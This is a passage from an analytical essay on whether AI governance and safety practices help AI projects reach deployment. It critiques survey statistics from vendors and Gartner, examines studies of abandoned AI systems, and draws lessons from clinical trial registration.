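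Databricks is well placed to test whether its gateway helps projects launch. Its documentation describes tables that record when an endpoint changed and when a customer deleted it. Among customers of similar size, the company could compare launches before and after each one switched on the gateway with launches over the same months at customers that hadn't yet done so. Projects that ended before anyone created an endpoint would still be missing, but this would be much better evidence than a single ratio. Databricks also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it charges for some of the gateway's features.

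The published figure does count against the view that governance usually stops companies from deploying AI at all, because many companies with a lot of AI in production evidently also use governance tools.

### Gartner's surveys

In May and June 2025, the research firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 people at organisations outside the IT software industry with at least 250 full-time employees. It announced in November that organisations which regularly audit and assess their AI systems are over three times more likely to achieve high value from generative AI.

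The value here is self-reported. If the same person described both the audits and the value, as is usual in such surveys, that person's general optimism may explain some of the link. A manager who set up the audits also has a reason to think they were worthwhile. An organisation that gave up on generative AI last year may be missing from the survey because it no longer has anyone whose job is to answer such questions.

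The ratio is hard to interpret without the percentages behind it. Gartner uses the word "likelihood" in its headline and "odds" in its subheading. If the figure is an odds ratio, the percentages could be 50% and 25%, which is only a twofold difference. If it means three times as likely, they could be 60% and 20%, or 6% and 2%, and the difference between those cases would matter to a manager deciding whether to pay for audits.

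Reverse causation is a problem here too. Nobody can regularly assess the performance of a system that isn't running, and a system that earns money is more likely to get an audit budget. The problem is especially clear in one of the governance practices Gartner lists, which it calls expanding rollouts safely. Organisations that expanded generative AI beyond low-risk uses and trusted users were 3.3 times more likely to report higher value. But a wider rollout is itself a form of deployment, so part of the evidence for governance is that organisations that deploy AI more widely report more value from it.

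Kjell Carlsson, a Gartner analyst, made a more careful claim than the one in the headline. He said the benefit depends on the practice, and that some practices only reduce risk and help with legal compliance. The other figures do vary, from 1.7 for ethics training to 2 for guidance tailored to people's roles.

Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) appears to draw on the same survey. It reports that organisations with a governance platform are 3.4 times more likely to be highly effective at AI governance. That outcome is almost part of what a governance platform is for, and it is not a measure of deployment or business value. Gartner published the finding alongside a forecast that spending on AI governance will pass $1 billion by 2030, and referred its clients to its guide to the products.

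An earlier Gartner (2025) survey of 432 people, conducted in late 2024, supports a different claim, that systems stay in use longer. In organisations with high "AI maturity", 45% of leaders said their AI projects stay in production for at least three years, against 20% in organisations with low maturity. Gartner credits robust governance, along with good engineering and a sensible choice of projects. But a system that had run for three years by late 2024 must have gone live by late 2021, and the lowest level on Gartner's maturity scale is "planning/beginning". An organisation that deployed its first system in 2023 couldn't have kept it running for three years by the time of the survey, however good its governance. A fair comparison would follow systems that went live in the same year.

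Gartner (2026) reported that organisations with successful AI projects invest up to four times more, as a share of revenue, in "foundational areas" than those with poor outcomes. These areas include governance, data quality, staff readiness and change management, so we can't tell how much of the extra spending went to governance. Grouping organisations by outcome and then comparing their spending is legitimate, as in a case-control study, but only if the spending came before the success. Successful projects also tend to attract larger budgets, so some of the spending may have come afterwards.

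### A survey that points the other way

Opponents of governance can also cite a statistic. In Zapier's *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report* (2026), 93% of leaders said that governance constraints at least occasionally keep AI projects in their organisations from reaching production. Zapier, which sells software for automating work, had a research company survey 100 leaders and 100 practitioners at firms with over 1,000 employees. Practitioners were three times as likely as leaders to say that governance almost always blocks projects.

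This evidence is no better than the evidence for governance. "At least occasionally" covers both a company that lost one project in a hundred and one that lost 99. It has no comparison group of companies without governance, whose projects also fail, perhaps more often. Respondents also had to judge why a project stopped, and a team may blame the review board for ending a project that had already run out of money. Where the board did stop a project, it may have been right to do so.

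Zapier also excluded companies that had only experimental pilots or no AI at all. This left out any company where governance had blocked every project, and any company whose pilots had all failed because nobody tested them. The exclusion could therefore make governance look better or worse than it is, and the survey doesn't show which.

Other answers in the survey make the 93% less striking. When Zapier asked leaders how teams deal with governance delays, only 2% said that projects are paused or abandoned. Most said that teams wait for approval, cut the project's scope or get an exception. Both results can be true if many companies have had projects blocked but each has blocked only a small share of its projects. A simple count of deployed and stopped projects can also miss cuts in scope, since a project that ships with half its planned features counts as a success.

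Zapier argues that manual reviews delay projects and that companies should build the controls into their software tools, so it is not opposed to governance. In the same survey, 96% of leaders agreed that building controls in this way helps teams move faster with confidence. But when leaders chose what had helped them scale AI securely, only 9% picked controls of this kind. Zapier and Databricks both sell software, and Zapier's finding that governance fails and Databricks' finding that it works each suit the company's commercial interests.

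### The UK's assurance roadmap

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) makes a weaker claim, that assurance can increase confidence in AI and so support adoption and economic growth. Assurance here means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, and it includes audits by outside firms.

That may well be true, but the roadmap cites no study that compares adoption with and without assurance. Its main numbers describe the assurance industry, which had 524 firms and added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The government thinks that contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country overcomes the barriers to widespread AI adoption. This forecast assumes that adoption makes assurance grow, not that assurance increases adoption.

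In the research behind the roadmap, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's technology department (DSIT), calls assurance "a derivative product", meaning that more use of AI is likely to lead to more assurance. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, from the consultancy Frontier Economics, describes the economic analysis. The consultancy estimated the market's current size and extended the growth of the past five years to reach £6.53 billion by 2035. This was a reasonable way to size a market, but the audit industry would also boom if companies adopted AI first and bought audits afterwards.

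DSIT collected some evidence on trust in focus groups with 35 members of the public, who judged technology by shortcuts such as a familiar brand, a recommendation or a certification mark. They wanted more detail about assurance for high-risk uses, and they distrusted assurance that came only from a developer with a profit motive. This makes it plausible that an independent audit would win over some users, though few people took part and the focus groups did not record what they went on to use. The department also commissioned a survey of 1,347 business leaders, but its published findings mostly cover how well they understood assurance, such as the 98% who had heard of risk assessments and the 35% who had heard of red-teaming.

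The roadmap describes the quality of the services on the market as "currently unclear" and cites a finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. A study of assurance in general would therefore mix good audits with useless ones, and might find no effect even if the good ones worked.

*Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026), from the trade body techUK, describes two new institutions that may produce better evidence. One is a consortium to build up the assurance profession. In its first year, it is due to produce a code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that auditors need. The other is an AI Economics Institute, which will study how firms adopt AI. The institute seems more likely to settle whether assurance helps AI systems reach deployment, provided that it records which firms bought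 assurance and whether they did so before or after deploying any AI.

### Arguments from aviation and other past technologies

Some people argue from history instead of AI data. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, an opinion piece for Transformer, Geoff Ralston writes that safety enables trust, which is "a prerequisite for progress". His main example is flying, which about five billion passengers a year do without hesitation because decades of careful work made it safe. His other example is cybersecurity, which he says enables the internet economy instead of slowing it down. Ralston founded the Safe AI Fund, which invests in companies that sell AI safety tools, and he names several of its investments in the piece.

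Aviation and the internet both succeeded, and a list of successes can't show what safety work did for them, for the same reason that a list of deployed projects can't. We would also need technologies that failed, and some of these might support Ralston's case. Passenger airships disappeared after the Hindenburg burned in 1937, which fits the idea that people abandon a technology they can't trust. But Concorde went through years of testing and still attracted few airlines.

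Concorde doesn't refute Ralston, though, because a prerequisite doesn't have to guarantee success. Technologies that spread while they were still dangerous are harder for him to explain. Tens of millions of cars were on American roads before federal rules required seat belts in new ones in 1968. The airline industry also grew when flying was far more dangerous than it is today. Growth may also have paid for some of the safety work, since a large airline can afford better maintenance than a small one. The history is compatible with a weaker claim, that safety work lets a technology grow further than it otherwise would, but we can't tell from aviation alone how much further.

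People who think the worries about AI are overblown make the mirror image of this argument. The investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have pointed to past fears that did not come true. In a public debate in 2023, LeCun mentioned Socrates' objections to writing and the belief that train passengers wouldn't be able to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. The reasoning is that if people usually overestimate the risks of new technology, they are probably overestimating those of AI.

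This list of examples also has survivorship bias. Writing and trains are on it because they turned out to be acceptably safe, and people who want to show that warnings are usually wrong are unlikely to think of airships or of pesticides that proved harmful. A fair test would start from all the serious warnings of some period, say the 1950s, and count how many came true.

A better version of the optimists' argument is that people make technologies safe by trial and error. Engines used to catch fire much more often, and engineers responded with firewalls and fire suppression. This is a good reason to expect that many faults in AI can be fixed too. But the argument credits safety to the people who worked on it, so it's a poor reason to skip that work. It also assumes that the early failures are small enough to learn from. None of this shows that AI is dangerous, since a badly chosen list of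 past technologies can't settle the question either way.

### The best case for the claims

These claims could still be true. The statistics behind them are weak, but the reasons given for expecting a benefit are sensible, and researchers can test some of those reasons without a complete list of projects.

The most convincing claim is that controls help AI systems reach deployment by earning trust, or more exactly permission. Wiley told TechTarget that chief information officers first ask whether they can control an AI system. Their companies might want an agent that answers questions about staff matters, but not one that would show the chief executive's tax form to anyone who asked. A sensible executive won't approve such a project without reliable access controls, so here the controls make deployment possible. Gartner's maturity survey is consistent with this. It found that business units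 trust new AI systems and are ready to use them in 57% of high-maturity organisations, compared with 14% of low-maturity ones, though the trust could also come from having systems that work.

A small experiment could test whether an audit helps an AI tool get chosen for a trial. Researchers could show hospital buyers the same description of a tool, give a randomly chosen half of them an independent audit report as well, and ask whether they would put the tool forward. This wouldn't require any records of failed projects. It would measure the audit's effect on only that decision, and other things could still stop the project later. If a buyer already requires an audit, no experiment is necessary, because the buyer won't accept a tool without one. But the benefit then comes from the requirement, and doesn't show that audits would help where nobody requires them.

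Safety practices may also help teams find faults early, when they take less work to fix. In Zapier's survey, 23% of leaders named the late discovery of data, security or compliance problems as the main source of friction between governance and speed. Dataiku argues that projects without governance often need rebuilding when an audit or a regulator exposes a gap. It also says that reviews that would have taken weeks take hours when the documentation already exists, but gives no measurements. A company could check this by comparing the hours its teams recorded for reviews and repairs before and after introducing the practice.

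Even if all these benefits are real, the practice could slow projects down overall. Suppose a test takes one week on every project and saves three weeks of rework on one project in five. It then saves an average of 0.6 weeks per project but takes one, so the average project ships later. To avoid a net delay, the test would have to save that much rework on at least a third of projects. Among Zapier's practitioners, 67% said that governance delays add nine or more hours to their work each month.

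A company that does this sum should include its stopped projects, because ending a hopeless one early also saves work.

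## Finding the projects that were stopped, withdrawn or never started

A company can usually list the AI projects it has stopped, if it wants to. Outsiders have to search for them, and the kinds of failure they find depend heavily on where they look.

### Public failures and private ones

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) looked for abandoned AI systems in the AIAAIC repository, a crowdsourced public list of incidents and controversies involving AI and other algorithms. They also ran an anonymous survey of people who commission, build or oversee AI systems. They define abandonment as a decision to stop building or using a system, which covers both stopped projects and withdrawn systems.

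In October 2025 the repository had 2,109 entries. Many of them describe how the organisation responded, and Chappidi and Singh searched those descriptions for words such as "scrapped", "halted" and "withdrawal". They found 143 entries and dropped 52, some because no AI system was involved and others because the organisation had only updated its system or later brought it back. Organisations had already deployed 77 (85%) of the remaining 91 systems before abandoning them. Ethical concerns such as bias or privacy contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions, and resource constraints to only 4.

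The survey's results were very different. Its 28 respondents described 17 cases, of which 14 involved development problems, such as unusable data or a model that didn't perform well enough. Resource constraints were involved in 9 and ethical concerns in 3. Five of the 17 were projects that had gone ahead although the respondent thought the organisation should have abandoned them. The paper's appendix covers the other 12, which organisations did abandon. It lists a development problem for all 12, a resource problem for 6 and an ethical concern for 3. Only one of the 12 had reached deployment.

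This sample is tiny and was recruited through LinkedIn, Slack, mailing lists and workshops, so it shouldn't be used to estimate percentages for the industry. Some of the paper's counts also differ between the text and the tables. For example, organisational problems contributed to 3 of the 91 repository cases in the text but 10 in a table. But the counts for ethical concerns and resources match, and the gap between 81 of 91 and 3 of 17 is too large for such errors to explain.

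Most of the gap probably comes from how cases get into each source, which leaves public records and insiders covering different sets of failed projects. People add a system to an incident repository because someone has objected to it, so nearly every abandoned system there will have an ethical concern attached. A team that gives up because it can't label its data doesn't make the news, and reporters rarely see a project's budget.

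The 77 withdrawn systems had been in use, so they count as successes for the claim that safety practices help more projects reach deployment. At most 14 of the 91 systems belong in the "Stopped" column of a table, and some of those never got beyond a proposal.

The choice of source could also change how useful a practice looks. Failures in the repository mostly involve the kinds of harm that an outside audit is meant to prevent, so an audit might have prevented some of these failures, but it could hardly have helped a project that had no usable data. A researcher who combines the two sources should therefore also report them separately.

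### Cancelled government systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, did a similar search for governments. Working at the Data Justice Lab, a research group, they found 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled:

| When it ended | Systems |
| --- | --- |
| During development or investigation | 3 |
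| After a pilot or test | 9 |
| After implementation or use | 31 |
| Through a pre-emptive ban or moratorium | 18 |

Redden and colleagues found ten times as many government systems cancelled after use as during development. Their search method explains this better than a real difference of that size. They asked researchers and civil society groups for cases they knew about, and ran keyword searches of news stories, government documents and websites, so they could find only projects that somebody outside the project had already heard of.

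A system in use affects people, often for years, and they can complain, sue or talk to a reporter. Of the 31 systems cancelled after use, 17 had drawn critical or investigative press coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge. Redden and colleagues found that in many cases the press had first revealed that the system existed. A project that an agency drops during development has no claimants or court case, and usually no reporter covers it. The 3 cancellations during development in the table could be most of those that happened or a tiny fraction.

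Bans are also easy to find because city councils pass them in public. Most of these bans concerned facial recognition. A council can pass a ban when there is no project to stop, so some of the 18 may not correspond to any planned system. Others may be withdrawals, since Redden and colleagues point out that police in these places may already have tried the technology through an outside supplier such as Clearview AI.

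Redden and colleagues say that their list may be incomplete, and that they partly wanted to learn what the public could easily find. The list is therefore much better evidence of why governments cancel systems than of how often they do. The reasons also differ from those in the AIAAIC cases. The most common factor was officials' doubt about whether the system worked, which contributed to 31 of the 61 decisions. Criticism or protest from civil society contributed to 26.

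In one of the cases, the German state of Baden-Württemberg invited an independent outside review of PRECOBS, a crime-prediction system it was trialling. The review informed the state's decision not to go ahead. This counts against the claim that such reviews help systems reach deployment but, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders are more likely to hear of this case than of a trial that ended without a review.

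### How critics get an algorithm withdrawn

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful, to study what happens between the first criticism of an algorithm and its abandonment. At the time of writing, organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms, most of them after deployment.

Johnson and colleagues divide the process into six phases, which can overlap or repeat: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for over a year before a public report revealed it. Students at Carnegie Mellon University then filed a public records request and learned that the city had not meaningfully consulted the communities concerned. Once critics have evidence, they try to spread it, and press coverage can have an effect quickly. Oregon's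 human services department had been piloting a tool for predicting child maltreatment for four years, and decided to halt it two weeks after an Associated Press story.

After a system is criticised, its owner responds to the critics and then repairs the system, drops it or carries on. When a user posted that a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association had given harmful advice, one of the association's vice presidents accused the user of lying, and later retracted the accusation. Most owners who abandoned an algorithm did so by choice. Court cases took years, and in Idaho the lawyers for people on a state care programme spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to secure a settlement.

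A project that seems to have ended may still be running. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the crime prediction software PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. Public records requests showed that the company still had contracts with dozens of other American cities.

The 24 of 40 isn't a success rate for campaigns, because Johnson and colleagues drew on incident databases, including AIAAIC, and chose cases partly because there was enough public material to reconstruct them. Their six phases also begin with an outsider discovering something, so they don't apply to a project that its own team drops before anyone objects. Few owners publicly explained why they had abandoned an algorithm, and Johnson and colleagues suspect that some had financial reasons they never mentioned.

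The study helps researchers search for withdrawn systems because it shows which kinds take longest to be withdrawn. Consumer products were withdrawn sooner than systems that organisations used on people who didn't know about them. A researcher who searches two years after launch will therefore find a larger share of the failed chatbots than of the failed benefit-scoring tools.

### What the industry failure rates count

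The best-known evidence on private companies is a handful of failure rates, ranging from under half of AI projects to nearly all of them.

The highest failure rate, 95%, comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIT's NANDA project. Estrada (2025) explained in Fortune that about 5% of AI pilots achieve rapid revenue growth, while the vast majority have little or no measurable effect on profit and loss. By that standard, a tool that staff use every day is a failure if it has no measurable effect on profit and loss. The report draws on a review of over 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at four conferences, none of which is a random sample of projects.

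It isn't clear that the 5% refers to one thing. Wing's *The State of AI in the Enterprise* quotes three versions of the claim from the MIT report: 5% of custom AI tools reach production, 5% of pilots extract millions in value, and 95% of organisations get zero return. Wing is an investment firm with a more optimistic survey of its own, but tools, pilots and organisations are clearly different units. Wing also notes that the MIT survey asked how many pilots companies had launched and how many were now deployed at scale, which doesn't seem to match any of the three versions.

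S&P Global (2025) surveyed 1,006 mid-level and senior professionals in North America and Europe. It found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production, up from 17% a year earlier. People often misquote this as the share of projects that fail. For projects, S&P Global reports that organisations scrap 46% on average between proof of concept and broad adoption. This is an average over organisations, so it can differ from the share of all projects that were scrapped. If one firm scraps 1 of 2 projects and another scraps 20 of 200, the average is 30%, although only about 10% of the 202 projects were scrapped.

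People attribute to the research organisation RAND the finding that more than 80% of AI projects fail, but RAND was citing the figure and didn't measure it. A RAND newsletter introduced it with the words "by some estimates", and said RAND's researchers had interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers to understand why projects fail. The trade publication ITPro also described the figure as research that RAND had cited. RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* is an interview study, and interviews about the causes of failure can't produce a failure rate. The 80% figure is therefore only as reliable as the estimates RAND cited.

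In 2024, Gartner predicted that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025. The often-quoted 30% may be accurate, but it is a forecast rather than a count of abandoned projects.

Other surveys measure success instead, using different denominators again. In Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), 25% of respondents said their organisation had moved at least 40% of its AI experiments into production. ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found 31% of prioritised use cases in production. Projects that aren't in production may have failed or may just be unfinished.

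These figures sound contradictory, but a single invented company could fit nearly all of them. Suppose it starts 20 pilots. It scraps 9, is still working on 5, and has 6 in use, of which one has clearly raised revenue:

| Measure | Result for this company | Published figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilots without rapid revenue growth (Estrada's account of the MIT report) | 19 of 20, or 95% | About 95% |
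| Projects scrapped (S&P Global) | 9 of 20, or 45% | 46% on average |
| Company abandoned most of its projects (S&P Global) | No | 42% of companies did |
| Use cases in production (ISG) | 6 of 20, or 30% | 31% |
| At least 40% of experiments in production (Deloitte) | No | 25% of respondents said yes |

So it makes no sense to say that failures fell from 95% to 46% between two surveys, or that a vendor whose customers scrap 40% of their projects is doing better than an industry average of 80%. The headline rates also can't show whether safety practices helped, because they don't separate projects that used one from projects that didn't.

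S&P Global found that organisations with lower failure rates were more likely to consider compliance, risk and data availability when choosing projects. This is relevant to the claim that safety practices help AI systems reach deployment, but choosing projects more carefully also changes which ones start.

### A search procedure

The best place to begin is with records that somebody made before the project's outcome was known. A researcher can fix a period, say 2022, list every project that appears in those records, and then find out what happened to each. Starting from news of cancellations would mostly bring back the cases the press already knew about. For public bodies, an official AI register might supply the list, but where there isn't one, the search could go roughly like this:

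1. Collect budgets and procurement notices. A council that wants software to screen benefit claims often has to publish a tender, and the tender stays on file if the project dies. Small experiments that a department pays for out of its general budget won't appear.
2. Send freedom-of-information requests. It's better to ask for every contract of a certain type signed in 2022, with its current status, than for "failed AI projects", because an agency may not regard its project as a failure. As Johnson and colleagues found, agencies sometimes release only part of what people ask for. Private companies are mostly beyond the reach of such requests.
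3. Look at old job postings. An insurer that advertised for three engineers to automate its claims decisions was at least planning a project. If no product followed, that's a lead to check.
4. Check public code repositories for projects that went quiet. A year without changes could mean that the team gave up, finished or moved the code somewhere private, so the researcher still has to ask.
5. Compare archived copies of product pages from successive years. A product that disappears may have been withdrawn, but it may also have a new name, as PredPol's maker did.
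6. Run a confidential survey of people who worked on AI projects. Most failures inside private companies will only turn up here.

The wording of the survey matters a lot. Chappidi and Singh asked about both abandoned and continued projects, but their respondents described 23 projects they thought it was right to continue and only 12 that their organisations had abandoned. A survey could reduce this imbalance by asking people to list the last five projects they worked on, in order of start date, before asking how any of them ended.

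For each project, the researcher should note the start date, the last sign of activity, the evidence that it ended and the date of any safety practice. The researcher must be able to record the outcome as "unknown", since a lack of recent activity doesn't prove that a project was cancelled. The researcher also needs a rule for partial endings. Chappidi and Singh mention that Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but later continued in Pittsburgh. This counts as a withdrawal if each city is a separate project, or a pause if the self-driving car is a single project across cities.

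If researchers searched hard for stopped projects but took the deployed ones from a vendor's website, the two groups would have different chances of being recorded as using the practice. Some of the difference between them would then come from the search.

### Estimating how many are still missing

A researcher who has two separate lists of stopped projects can use their overlap to estimate roughly how many projects the search missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. They catch some, mark them and put them back, and then see how many fish in a second catch are marked.

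Suppose one list of stopped projects comes from procurement records and has 60 entries, another comes from a survey and has 90, and 18 projects are on both. The survey found 18 of the 60 procurement projects, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all stopped projects, then its 90 entries are 30% of the total, and the total is 300. In general:

estimated total = (size of list A × size of list B) / number on both = (60 × 90) / 18 = 300

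The two lists contain 132 different projects, so about 168 are missing from both.

The method requires that both lists cover the same kind of project over the same period and that projects are matched correctly between them. If a project changed its name and the researcher counts it as two, the overlap shrinks and the estimate grows. Missing 3 of the 18 matches would raise the estimated total from 300 to 360.

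The more serious assumption is that being on one list doesn't make a project more likely to be on the other. That fails if both lists depend on press coverage. Suppose there really are 300 stopped projects, and the press covered 100 of them. List A has half of the covered projects and 5% of the others, which is 50 plus 10. List B has 70% of the covered projects and 10% of the others, which is 70 plus 20. The lists again have 60 and 90 entries. But about 35 of the covered projects will be on both, along with one of the others, so the overlap is 36 and the estimate is

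(60 × 90) / 36 = 150

which is half the true number. The overlap is large because both lists favour the same well-known projects, and this makes each list look more complete than it is. Using the cases from Johnson and colleagues and those from Chappidi and Singh as the two lists would be a mistake of this kind, since both drew on the AIAAIC repository. A procurement list and a confidential survey should be less closely connected, though a large project is still more likely than a small one to be in both.

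The estimate can also be too high. This happens when one list mostly covers hospitals and the other mostly covers banks, because few projects will then be on both.

The estimate also leaves out projects that could not have appeared on either list. Suppose another 500 stopped projects left no procurement record, and everyone who worked on them signed an agreement not to discuss them. These projects add nothing to list A, list B or the overlap, so the estimate is the same whether or not they exist. A third list can help to show whether pairs of lists depend on each other, but it can't reveal projects that had no chance of being on any of them. The figure of 300 therefore covers only the kind of projects that these lists can find, and the true number of those is probably higher if the lists share a source.

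For judging a safety practice, separate estimates for projects with and without it are more useful than one total. Suppose the lists of 60 and 90 split like this:

| Stopped projects | List A | List B | On both | Found in all | Estimated total | Share found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the practice | 24 | 36 | 12 | 48 | 72 | 67% |
| Without the practice | 36 | 54 | 6 | 84 | 324 | 26% |

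The search found two-thirds of the stopped projects that used the practice, but only about a quarter of the others. These shares estimate the recording probabilities s10 and s00. If the researcher has every deployed project, the selection factor is 0.26/0.67, so the recorded odds ratio would be about 0.39 times the true one, and a helpful practice could easily look harmful. The two totals add up to 396, compared with the pooled estimate of 300, which was too low because projects with the practice were easier to find on both lists.

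### Projects that never started

Projects that never started need separate treatment because a safety practice can affect whether projects start without changing what happens to those that do. A risk committee may reject a proposal, or the prospect of a six-month audit may deter a manager from proposing anything, in which case no committee hears about the idea.

The S&P Global finding about choosing projects shows why this matters. Suppose a company has 100 ideas for AI projects. Without a risk screen, it starts all of them and deploys 50, or 50%. With a screen, it rejects 40 and starts 60. If all 40 would have failed anyway, the company still deploys 50 systems, and the deployment rate among started projects rises to 83%. If 10 of the 40 would have worked, it deploys only 40 systems, but the rate still rises to 67%. Counting only started projects makes the screen look like an improvement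 in both cases, even though ten fewer systems reach users in the second. The screen may still have been worthwhile if it saved the cost of 30 failures or if some of those ten systems would have done harm.

Rejected proposals are the easiest of these projects to find. If a company or hospital has an intake process, its files may show what people proposed, when, and why it was rejected. But many organisations don't have such files. Most of the practitioners Chappidi and Singh surveyed reported no specific process for deciding whether to go ahead with an AI system. Public bodies leave more records, and the Data Justice Lab could study New Zealand's decision not to use a model that predicted which children were at risk of abuse. Even so, Redden and colleagues found it hard to learn where such decisions were being made.

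Deterrence leaves weaker evidence. Intake records can show whether the number of proposals fell after an organisation began to require audits. A fall could also come from a budget cut, so it would help to compare a department that got the new rule with one that didn't. Interviewers can ask managers which ideas they considered last year and decided not to propose. Managers will forget some of these ideas, and may blame the audit for an idea they had already lost interest in.

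Some evidence suggests that deterrence happens. Chappidi and Singh cite earlier research by Chappidi and others that found that record-keeping requirements, including those in the EU's data protection law, can dissuade practitioners from building systems that record protected data. Record-keeping is a different practice from auditing, though, and the finding doesn't show how many projects the requirements prevented.

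There will be no record of an idea that an engineer dropped before writing it down, or of a start-up that nobody founded because its market looked too heavily regulated. These can't be counted, even in principle, without a rule for when an idea becomes a project. Researchers could count an idea from the moment someone writes it down and asks for money. They could then count rejected proposals directly, but could measure deterrence only as a change in how many proposals arrive.

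## Registering projects before their outcome is known

A search for stopped projects finds only those that left a trace. A register makes the search unnecessary, but only if teams have to enter every eligible project before they know its outcome.

Suppose a government funds 200 AI projects, and half of them go through an early safety review. The review has no effect on how many projects reach deployment, which is 60 out of 100 in both groups, but it finds fatal flaws sooner. Of the 40 reviewed projects that fail, 30 stop before the pilot. Of the 40 unreviewed ones, only 10 do. What a register shows depends on when teams have to enter:

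| Entry required at | Deployed with the review | Deployed without the review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funding | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Pilot | 60 of 70 (86%) | 60 of 90 (67%) |
| Deployment | 60 of 60 (100%) | 60 of 60 (100%) |

If a register starts at the pilot, the estimated risk ratio for the review is about 1.3, because most of the reviewed projects that failed are missing. A register that starts at deployment can show which systems organisations later withdrew, but however carefully it is kept, it contains no projects that were stopped before deployment.

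Registering projects early doesn't prevent bias if registration is optional. Suppose the reviewed teams register all 100 of their projects, and 60 reach deployment. The other teams register only the 50 projects they feel confident about, and 40 reach deployment. The unreviewed projects then seem to do better, at 80% against 60%, even though every team that registered did so on the first day.

### What the regulator knew about antidepressants

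Medicine has relied on registers for about twenty years, after a long period in which trials with good results were more likely to appear in journals. For some drugs, researchers can check the journals against a nearly complete list of trials, because a company that wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug must report the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, including the failures.

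In 2008, the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues used the FDA's files to check the published evidence on 12 antidepressants. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of many such cases, gives the counts for the 74 trials:

| The FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Not published | Published as positive | Published as not positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 38 | 1 | 37 | 0 |
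| Negative or questionable | 36 | 22 | 11 | 3 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of those (94%) looked positive in print. The FDA considered 38 of the 74 (51%) positive. Unpublished trials explain about half of this gap, since 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) would have been positive if every article had matched the FDA's view. The rest of the gap came from 11 trials that looked positive in print but not in the FDA's files. Overall, the published trials exaggerated the drugs' effect by 32%.

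A register of AI projects would have to keep stopped projects on the list and prevent teams from changing the definition of success once they know the result.

### How registration became hard to avoid

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials. In 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began requiring researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first patient if they wanted to publish it. A 2007 US law required sponsors to report the results of many trials.

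Journals can enforce their rule without inspectors. Their only penalty is refusing to publish an unregistered trial, which affects only trials that somebody wants to publish, and those are usually the ones that worked. But researchers don't know at the start which trials will work, so they have to register every trial they might want to publish, including those that later fail.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately published all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%), compared with about a tenth of the negative trials of older drugs. The newer drugs' effect was exaggerated by 0.05 standard deviations, half the 0.10 found for the older drugs.

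Their list of trials also allows a rough check on registration. Of the 15 negative trials, 8 have a number in a public trial register. All 8 appeared in a journal, compared with 1 of the 7 without a number. But five of the six missing trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so the history of that drug could explain much of the difference. The published results of two of the eight registered trials also conflicted with the FDA's, so registration didn't guarantee accurate reporting.

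The FDA's files also have a survivorship problem. Turner and colleagues took their trials from the packages for approved drugs, so the comparison leaves out drugs that their makers abandoned before approval. The files are a good check on what journals published about approved antidepressants, but they can't show how often new antidepressants fail.

### Heart trials before and after

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found an even larger change in heart medicine. They examined 55 large drug and supplement trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

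Unpublished trials can't explain much of this, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. Kaplan and Irvin suspect that researchers used to measure many things and report whichever came out best. In 12 of the 25 later trials, some other measure of heart health improved significantly. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, about half of these trials could have reported a success.

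Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. Routine heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Registration also coincided exactly with the later period, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Of the 25 later trials, 12 were first funded before the 1997 law, so they can't have been registered at the start. Their researchers registered them before publication, which is a weaker safeguard than registering before enrolling the first patient.

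Evidence from other trials is mixed. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones. This may be because sponsors registered the trials they expected to go well. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* analysed 486 published trials and found that 89% of the unregistered trials reported favourable findings, against 64% of the registered ones. But nearly a quarter of the trials (96 of 417) were published even though they were unregistered or had been registered only after researchers began measuring the main outcome.

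Compliance with the 2007 law has been patchy too. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in the Lancet in 2020 that sponsors had posted results for 64% of the trials that were due, and on time for 41%. Those figures are several years old, but they show that records can remain incomplete more than a decade after reporting becomes a legal duty.

### AI registers in late 2026

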